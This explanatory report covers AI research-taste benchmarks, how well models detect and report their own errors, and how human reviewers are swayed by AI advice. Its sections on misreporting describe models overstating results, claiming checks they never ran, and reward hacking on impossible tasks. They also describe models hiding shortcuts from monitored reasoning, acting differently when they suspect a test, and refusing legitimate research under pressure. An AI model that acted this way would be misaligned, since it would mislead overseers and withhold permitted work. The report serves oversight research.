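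Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal measures the last two with eight machine-learning tasks, each with a score to maximise. The model or human expert under test describes experiments in words, and a separate agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 codes and runs them. This separates the choice of experiments from programming skill. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each as the baseline.

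They measure taste as a ratio of computing times:

compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach score s / model's hours to reach score s

Here s is the worse of the model's and the expert's final scores, and whichever did worse counts as having used all 40 hours. If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to matching the expert in about 17 hours. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

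Epoch AI's InnovationEval tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their gains with those of SDPO, a method neither model had seen. By a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

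| | TasteVal | InnovationEval |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 5.5 (best of 20) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 |
| Task | Raise the score on a set problem | Invent a new training method |
| Processor time | 40 hours | 3,000 hours |
| Compared with | Best expert attempt under the same limits | A successful published method |
| Result | Same score with 2.3 times less computing | Sol: 15% of the method's gain; Fable 5: no improvement |

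Both results can be true because a model can win TasteVal without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature for the origins of 540 solutions that models had submitted. None contained a component new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs. The experts had not invented anything either. Of their solutions, 72% combined published components, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% modified a component. Opus 5.5 was better than the experts at choosing and combining known techniques. That skill helps much less in InnovationEval, and Owen and Bye think Sol got even its small gain by copying earlier methods.

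The two tests also measure different things. The compute multiplier depends on how soon a model reaches the expert's score, and exceeding that score does not raise the multiplier. It has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of each model's final result, regardless of speed, which has doubled only every 14.6 months. Epoch AI measured the size of the gain, which is closer to this second measure.

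The human comparison also differs. TasteVal's experts worked under the same limits as the models, whereas SDPO is one successful idea that Epoch AI picked afterwards from everything the field had tried. Nobody gave human researchers the same assignment and 3,000 hours, and many of them might also have produced little. The 15% therefore shows how far Sol was from a good published idea, and the gap between Sol and a typical researcher may be smaller.

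Opus 5.5 is newer than the two models Epoch AI tested, but this probably explains only part of the gap. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did not match the paper's results, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text. Carrying out a known idea was evidently difficult too. TasteVal has a separate agent carry out the models' ideas, but this seems to raise their scores very little, since Opus 4.8's multiplier fell only from 0.84 to 0.80 when it did its own programming.

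Other evidence also indicates that models are better at recombining ideas than at inventing them. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave several models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a research task without internet access. It withheld access partly because earlier agents had relied too heavily on other people's solutions. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

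Outside such tests, researchers seldom have a reliable score to maximise. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four of their tasks without telling the models how their work would be scored. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The comparison also put the model at a disadvantage, because the experts had known how they would be scored. The models built their own tests, and Opus 5.0 did this better than the older Opus 4.5, which often used leftover training data that predicted the real score poorly.

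Neither TasteVal nor InnovationEval let the models choose the problem, as a research leader must. Anthropic came closer with a separate benchmark called TASTE, in which models judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in all 92 pairs. Fable 5 agreed with the experts' preference in 60% of cases, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. Agreement with experts is an imperfect standard because nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed.

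Experts' judgement has weaknesses too. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), professionals built financial models that were well organised and mechanically sound, and they followed instructions better than AI agents did. But some of their forecasts assumed that a cost would stay at a fixed percentage of sales, or averaged a few recent years despite a visible trend. By Anthropic's figures, when an expert overrules a model about which project to pursue, another expert would disagree with her nearly a quarter of the time.

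## Whether models notice and report their own errors

A supervisor who can't read everything could start with the parts where the model's confidence was lowest, if low confidence were a good guide to errors. She could also skip checks the model had already run, if she could trust its reports of them.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an agent completes 100 drainage calculations and attaches a confidence level to each. It is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. An agent that attaches 80% to every calculation and gets 80 right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence levels don't help an engineer decide which calculations to check. If she has time to check only 20, she has to pick at random, and on average she will find four of the 20 errors.

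An expert choosing which results to review needs the model to have discrimination, the tendency to give right results more confidence than wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by pairing every success with every failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence. If ties count as half, an agent that always states the same confidence scores 0.5, no better than guessing.

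For calibration, they group the results by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. They also use a score that combines both properties:

Brier-based score = 1 − (1/T) × Σ (c − y)²

Here c is the confidence, y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and T is the number of tasks. Three imaginary agents, each with 80 right results out of 100, show how the measures differ:

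| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier-based score | Errors found in the 20 least confident results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on everything | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 4 |
| 90% on 80 results (72 right), 40% on 20 (8 right) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 12 |
| 60% on every right result, 50% on every wrong one | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 20 |

The badly calibrated agent in the last row is the most useful for choosing what to check, although its Brier-based score is the lowest. An engineer who kept a log would soon learn that the answers it rates at 60% are right, but a log couldn't make a constant 80% rating more informative. Calibration helps instead with deciding whether the expected number of errors is low enough to skip checking altogether.

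In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, recent models were better calibrated but not consistently better at discrimination, so supervisors can better estimate how many results are wrong, but not necessarily which ones. The overall reliability score does not separate the two, because its predictability component is only the Brier-based score. If an agent that is right 80% of the time claims 80% confidence in every result instead of 100%, its Brier-based score rises from 0.80 to 0.84, but the engineer still has to pick at random which results to check.

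Even with useful discrimination, some accepted results can still be wrong. If the engineer accepted every result that the agent in the middle row rated at 90%, eight of those 80 results would be wrong.

### Why training rewards confident guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of why models state false things confidently. It argues that hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, start when a model learns from text and persist because of how developers score it afterwards.

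A language model can learn spelling from millions of examples, but birthdays follow no pattern, so the model has little to go on when a birthday appears only once in its training text. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that, after pretraining, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

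Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting it doesn't know. Developers who select and tune models for high scores end up favouring models that guess.

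When OpenAI published the paper, it compared two of its models on a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly all of them and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Ranking the models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks announce a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right then expects to gain

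p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and with 90% it costs nine.

Some researchers have since adopted penalties for wrong answers. In November 2025 the company Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that adds a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer. Under this scoring, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. Only three models scored above zero at launch. Damani and colleagues had already changed how models are trained in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They rewarded a model for being right and deducted the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome, as in the Brier score. This improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

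Most tests of whole jobs still give models an incentive to submit doubtful work. On the Remote Labor Index or METR's tasks, an agent that stops and explains why it could not finish scores no better than one that submits bad work. Kalai and colleagues' theory concerns factual answers, so applying it to long tasks is an extrapolation, but the incentive is the same.

Better scoring also can't replace discrimination, the ability to tell which questions one is likely to get wrong. Without it, an agent can't decline the right questions. If it believes it has an 80% chance of being right on every question, it will answer all of them when the confidence threshold is 75% and none when it is 90%.

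### False and overstated reports

An agent's report can be misleading even when nobody has asked it for a confidence. The culvert calculation could go wrong in three ways:

- The agent claims a check that it never made. The note reads "confirmed by a second method", but the agent ran only one. Schwartz caught Claude doing this when it declared parts of his calculation verified.
- The agent stops after the first error it finds. It corrects a wrong unit and pronounces the note sound, while the flow still comes from the wrong rainfall station.
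- The agent presents a tuned result as a derived one. It adjusts the roughness of the channel until the flow matches an old flood mark, then reports the flow as if it followed from a survey. The factor of 0.27 in Nguyen's cosmology program was a number of this kind.

Only inventing a check requires a false statement. An agent that stops early may honestly report the error it fixed, and an agent that tunes a number may treat it as an ordinary free parameter, as Nguyen's did. Training a model not to lie might therefore not prevent early stopping or tuning.

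The problems also differ in how hard they are to detect. A layperson or a program can detect an invented check by comparing the agent's claim with the log of what it ran. Someone has to find the remaining errors to know that an agent stopped too early, and a reviewer usually has to know where a number should come from to recognise that it was tuned. Invented checks are therefore the easiest of the three to measure at scale, and probably the easiest to remove through training.

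### How often models misreport

Developers publish some rates in system cards, which report their own tests of new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, includes a test of how honestly the model summarises its coding work. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide to the card for programmers, 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized line, so the drop may partly reflect the difference in size. The rate in everyday work could be higher or lower, depending on how often the model has something awkward to report.

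Anthropic also gives models tasks with no honest solution, where the right response is to report that the task is impossible. A model that satisfies the test anyway, for instance by writing code that recognises the test's inputs, is "reward hacking", which means earning the score without doing the task. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, gives these rates for two models from the first half of 2026:

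| Impossible task | Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problem | None | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding problem | Do not hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Do not hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

These rates show how often a model will produce something that looks finished when it should have reported failure. They are not rates of lying, because a model can cheat and then admit it. The same instruction can help one model and not another. Telling Mythos Preview not to hack cut its rate by more than two-thirds on the interface tasks, while Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the instruction than without it, perhaps by chance.

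New releases are not always more honest. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more likely to assert something it knew to be false when instructed to by a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions). A firm that instructs an agent to sound positive should therefore not assume that it will still report bad news. The same card said that Anthropic's monitoring had found no long-term strategic deception, so the weakness is closer to excessive compliance than to plotting.

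*Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also examines compliance under pressure, in the context of research ethics. The researchers wrote 18 requests that involve misconduct, such as removing samples because they do not support the hypothesis, and paired each with a similar but legitimate request, such as removing samples that the lab notebook records as contaminated. The models saw each request without pressure, with an anonymous institutional notice, or with an appeal from a named senior researcher, and then answered ten multiple-choice questions about it.

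Under the strongest pressure, the 18 model variants scored between 55.8 and 71.6 out of 100. Tripathi and colleagues describe this as failing about one in three decisions that matter for integrity. Much of the loss came from excessive caution, so this is not a one-in-three chance of misconduct. On legitimate requests, the average score fell from 75.3 without pressure to 61.4 under institutional notices, because models refused acceptable research. On misconduct requests, it fell from 74.8 to 68.8 when a senior researcher appealed to the model directly. A third of the score depended on picking the exact type of misconduct from a list of 19 options, and models often chose the right action without naming the violation correctly.

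Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were not reliably better, and a small model, Qwen 3.5 Flash 9B, had the highest overall score. The study included GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 but none of the leading models of late 2026. It tested how models respond to other people's requests, which may poorly predict how they describe their own work.

### Developers' claims and outside tests

Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 questions and verifies its own work. The company's product page says that on long runs, the model builds controls and flags results that don't reproduce. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that testers found the new models communicated more clearly than earlier ones. Clearer communication does not necessarily make a model's reports more accurate.

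The outside evidence partly supports Anthropic. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards, and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this mainly on the model's performance at speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the summary. A model that tests its own work should do especially well on such tasks, because it can measure whether each change helped. But METR judged what the model achieved, and a model can achieve more without describing its results more accurately.

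Models still judge their own work poorly when the results are harder to measure. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the models' system card on an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 for difficult scientific planning. Most participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without it. But Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing literature that was only superficially relevant and overstating the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Anthropic called the model poorly calibrated about novelty and about which technical details mattered.

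METR (2026) found a similar weakness in an earlier test, in June, when it gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task. The model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A report can mislead in this way even if every sentence is true, by leading with a measure that hardly matters but on which the method did well. Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 overstated their results also comes from open-ended research.

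A supervisor can therefore put more trust in Fable 5.2's statement that a program now runs twice as fast, which she can confirm by running it, than in its statement that a method is new or a discrepancy is unimportant, which takes an expert to check.

Another weakness of developers' tests is that models increasingly recognise them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If models behave better when they suspect a test, system cards understate the rates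 of bad behaviour in ordinary work, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

A 2026 investigation of several models, *why do models task game*, found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, how capable the grader was, and whether partial success would earn points. Gaming rates from a closely watched test may therefore not apply to an agent that works overnight with nobody reading its output.

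### Shortcuts missing from the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. A supervisor who can read this text may find shortcuts that the final report omits, because models often describe them there. Developers monitor the reasoning for the same purpose. The reasoning is useful for this only as long as the model keeps writing down what it is doing, and training can change that.

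*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by accident, to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end.

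*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage of the report showing that words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. Someone who monitored only those words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half when it was increasing.

The model could avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Shortcuts still earned reward when they worked, so the model would lose less reward by not mentioning them than by not taking them. In a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the percentages do not describe Gemini 4 Argon. Google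 gives this result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

A model's written reasoning may not reveal that it is cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with openly available models that learned to cheat during training. In some runs, the researchers added a common penalty, the KL penalty, which keeps a model's output close to what it would have written before that training. Those models also learned to cheat, but their reasoning described solving the problem properly. A likely explanation is that the original model would have described solving the problem honestly, so the penalty preserved that description while the behaviour changed.

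Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning when asked to. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and that developers did not know this at the time because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. The reasoning of a model with such control is weaker evidence that the model isn't hiding anything, though having the control doesn't mean that it is.

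A model's final report deserves more caution than its reasoning. Developers can choose not to grade the reasoning, but they have to grade the answer, and the report is part of the answer. If graders prefer reports of success and can't always tell whether the success is real, training will favour reports that sound successful. The accident in Google's training run showed on a small scale the same pressure that always applies to final reports.

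For a reviewer, an admission is therefore much stronger evidence than silence. An agent that writes "I adjusted the roughness coefficient to match the flood mark" is unlikely to have made this up, and the reviewer can check that coefficient directly. An agent that mentions no adjustment may still have made one. Suppose one solution in ten involves a shortcut and sound solutions never mention one. With Google's starting rate, about 1.2% of the solutions without any mention would still contain a shortcut, and with the final rate about 3.9%. Silence lowers the risk from 10% in both cases, but the remaining risk is about three times as high after training that punished admissions.

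She also can't tell from the text which of these rates applies to the agent she is using. She can ask it to save the output of every check and to list every number it fitted, with the data it used. Even someone who doesn't know hydraulics can then spot a claimed check with no saved output. Finding a fitted number that the agent left off the list still takes someone who knows where the number should have come from.

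## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Even a reviewer who knows where a number should have come from may not notice that it came from somewhere else. Reviewers make errors, as every other part of the process does, either by approving wrong results or by changing correct ones. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can score both doctors' and models' answers against known diagnoses.

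### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, an engineer might accept an agent's flow figure for a culvert even though last year's flood was twice as large. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The engineer may not think of branches that could block the pipe if the agent's note doesn't mention them.

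Omissions are harder to find by reading. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this argument about legal drafts. A lawyer can look up a citation and discover that the model invented it, but nothing in the draft points to a precedent that the model missed. She has to repeat the research to find it.

When an AI system fails to flag a problem, reviewers may be less likely to notice it than if they were working alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in England's National Health Service. They read 60 examinations with and without prompts from an AI system. For cancers the system missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

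The usual explanation is limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip an independent check when they are under mental load. Effort also matters. In a randomised experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work.

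### Doctors who received wrong advice

The most direct test for language models took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional sources. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

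Graders who did not know which advice a doctor had seen scored the doctor's reasoning on each of six cases. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, while those given advice with errors planted in three of the cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If both groups scored the same on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

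Training did not make these doctors immune to wrong advice. But Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It also had no group working without AI, so it leaves open whether half-wrong advice is worse than none.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, used GPT-4's own errors instead of planted ones. They asked 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and a scan. Some worked alone. Others saw GPT-4's single best diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

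When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw only the diagnosis gave the same one 25% to 31% of the time, and those who also saw its reasoning did so 30% of the time. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses gave GPT-4's wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so doctors stop looking for other diagnoses. These rates are rough, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistake without GPT-4.

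Two pathology studies of AI systems built to read tissue images seem to differ on how often experts change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's estimate. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of the cells in a sample, then saw the AI's estimate. They changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those changes, about 7% of all assessments, turned a right answer into a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

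*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports harm from adopting a wrong AI answer in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the system was wrong only 120 times, so its errors misled the pathologist about one time in ten. These pathologists saw far fewer wrong answers than their counterparts in other trials, so the low overall rate doesn't necessarily mean they were more alert.

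### How much expertise protects a reviewer

Sánchez describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment differed from real screening, where far fewer suggestions are wrong and patients depend on the outcome.

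Other studies also find that less experienced people are more prone to automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with a higher level of training had about 90% lower odds of automation bias, but the sample is too small for that figure to be reliable.

Less experienced people also can gain more when the model is right. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the improvement.

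Beginners can't easily tell whether AI's influence is making them more or less accurate. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students, of whom 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups gave the AI higher ratings for influence than the students whose accuracy stayed the same.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) is more encouraging about experts. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which experts did tasks from their own jobs found much weaker bias or none. But the Pakistani trial shows that familiar work doesn't always protect experts, since diagnosing a written case is close to what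 doctors do every day.

### Supervising work outside one's own field

These medical trials compare people with more and less training in the same profession. The evidence about people who use a model for work outside their profession, such as an engineer who asks for a chemical analysis, is mostly anecdotal.

*Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (Zabludoff, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a course on galaxies at the University of Arizona in autumn 2025. Seven first-year doctoral students, five of them specialising in other branches of astronomy, used models such as ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to attempt original research. Most spent five to ten hours with the models. By the end of the semester every student had a draft with new results, but no draft was ready to submit to a journal. About half the students thought the models had saved them time.

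The students caught many errors that take more patience than expertise to find. They opened each paper and found that about 20% of the time, the models had returned a false citation, a wrong link or an inaccurate summary. When one student asked for published measurement uncertainties, the models often made up values equal to 10% of the measurement.

A simulation of triple stars passing a clump of dark matter contained an error that was harder to find. The results were physically impossible, and neither ChatGPT nor Gemini could identify the cause. The student, who had done research on galaxies before the course, eventually traced much of the problem to the Milky Way's tidal field, for which the language models had mixed parameters from two different papers.

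The class warned researchers to be particularly careful when using models on open problems outside their own field, where the output is much harder to examine critically. Models made simplifying assumptions without asking and cited nothing to support them, so the students could not judge whether the assumptions were reasonable. Yet one student, who knew very little about galaxies at the start, said that this was exactly why the models had saved time, so the people who gain most from a model's knowledge may be the least able to check it.

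The course had no comparison group, and the models it used are now more than a year old. A list of errors students caught also can't include errors nobody noticed. The warning is therefore informed opinion, though it agrees with the medical trials.

An AI's wrong answers can mislead reviewers who have no special knowledge. In *Thinking Fast, Slow and Artificial*, 1,372 members of the public answered reasoning puzzles and could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. In the first of three studies, compared with people who had no assistant, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. The puzzles tempt people towards a quick wrong answer but need no training to solve, so participants could have checked the assistant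 by thinking harder.

Flawed model output can persuade even experts at first. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. None produced a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and based on the right provisions. The models cited laws that don't exist and applied real ones to irrelevant points, but the judgments looked formally correct and the expert jury initially found them convincing. The jury had the knowledge to revise that impression, but a layperson would have kept it.

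Physicists see the same problem in "vibe physics", in which amateurs develop theories by chatting with a model. 4gravitons' *Microdosing Vibe Physics*, a physicist's blog post from August 2025, objects that the amateurs supply the intuition and leave the checking to AI, which was then bad at it. Models have since become far better at calculation, as GPT-6 Astra's 98% on TheoPhysEval shows. But a correct calculation can't fix a wrong idea, and an amateur may not recognise signs in the result that the idea is wrong.

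A reviewer from outside the field can still supervise usefully. She can look for checks that the agent claimed but never ran, open the cited sources, and run the code. These steps cover errors that anyone could recognise once they looked. For other errors, she is relying on how often the model is right about that kind of task, so she needs either good measurements of its accuracy or an expert.

### When experts overrule correct work

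Suppose a reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong results she sees and spoils a share s of the right ones. If the model alone is right with probability a, then

accuracy after review = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

For a reviewer who corrects half of the wrong results and spoils 5% of the right ones, this gives:

| Model alone | After review |
|---|---|
| 60% | 77% |
| 80% | 86% |
| 91% | 91% |
| 99% | 95% |

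A reviewer who greatly improves a weak model's work makes a nearly perfect model's work worse. Review lowers accuracy once the model's own accuracy exceeds c/(c + s), here about 91%, where c is the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects and s is the share of right answers the reviewer makes wrong. If models keep improving and the reviewer doesn't, review will eventually make their work less accurate.

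This helps to explain why, in the best-known study of human-AI pairs, the pairs did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. That study, a 2024 MIT meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covered 106 experiments. Adding the AI improved results when people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

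An August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, covered by Medical Economics, predicts that doctors who correct AI will increasingly make its results worse. Two of the essay's four writers have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases.

Many of the experiments in the meta-analysis predate current models, but newer trials show a similar pattern. Three of them measured doctors alone, doctors with a model, and the model alone:

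| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 50 doctors (reported by Sánchez) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Customised GPT-4, 70 doctors (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| GPT-5, 97 participants (Bentegeac and colleagues) | 37% | 58% | 77% |

In the 50-doctor trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 made no significant difference. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases but changed how doctors worked with the model. Its version of GPT-4 listed where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors improved by 7 to 10 points, and their remaining gap with the model was not statistically significant. The model alone scored about the same in both trials, so the researchers attribute the improvement to the new way of working. When the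 model gave a second opinion, the doctors' scores for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of experts rejecting correct work. The participants, mostly French kidney specialists, listed up to three diagnoses for each difficult case. Those in the AI group then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their answers. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Only one initially correct answer became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

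This is nearly the opposite of the result in Pakistan, where doctors accepted too much of the model's advice. One possible reason is that the kidney specialists had to commit to an answer before seeing the model's, which could have made them harder to mislead but also harder to help. The cases and models also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Before seeing any suggestions, the AI group scored 25%, well below the 37% of the group that never had AI. They may have tried less hard because they expected help.

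Radiologists have also given AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but its help did not improve their average accuracy. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, whose team ran the study, calls this "automation neglect".

All of these trials used cases that someone had condensed into a clean description with one right answer. Someone who only reads the description can't notice that the patient looks frightened or that the survey of the stream is out of date, so the trials leave out some of what a human contributes. Technical work also favours review more than diagnosis does, because an engineer who doubts a calculation can hold it back and ask for another check, while a doctor in a trial has to give an answer. The engineer's false alarm takes time but doesn't put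 a wrong result into use. On much of this work, models are also far below the break-even point. When a client would accept only 41% of a model's freelance projects, even a mediocre reviewer can help.

### Aids for the reviewer

An aid for reviewers has to help them accept less wrong work without making them reject more correct work. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that found people over-rely on AI less when they are asked to decide before seeing its answer. But the kidney specialists decided first and rejected a lot of good advice.

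Everett and colleagues compared doctors who saw the model's answer before giving their own with doctors who answered first, and found no significant difference in overall scores. On final diagnoses and next steps, doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. The order also affected the model's answers. In a sample of cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, compared with 3% when the model did. A supervisor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore leave her own answer out of the request.

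*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that AI explanations can increase over-reliance, but can reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. This fits a randomised study summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), in which visual explanations did not stop biased AI recommendations from making doctors less accurate.

In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. A specialist can compare each step with the scan, but GPT-4 also gave more correct answers in this format. The advantage over the other formats disappeared when the researchers kept only cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

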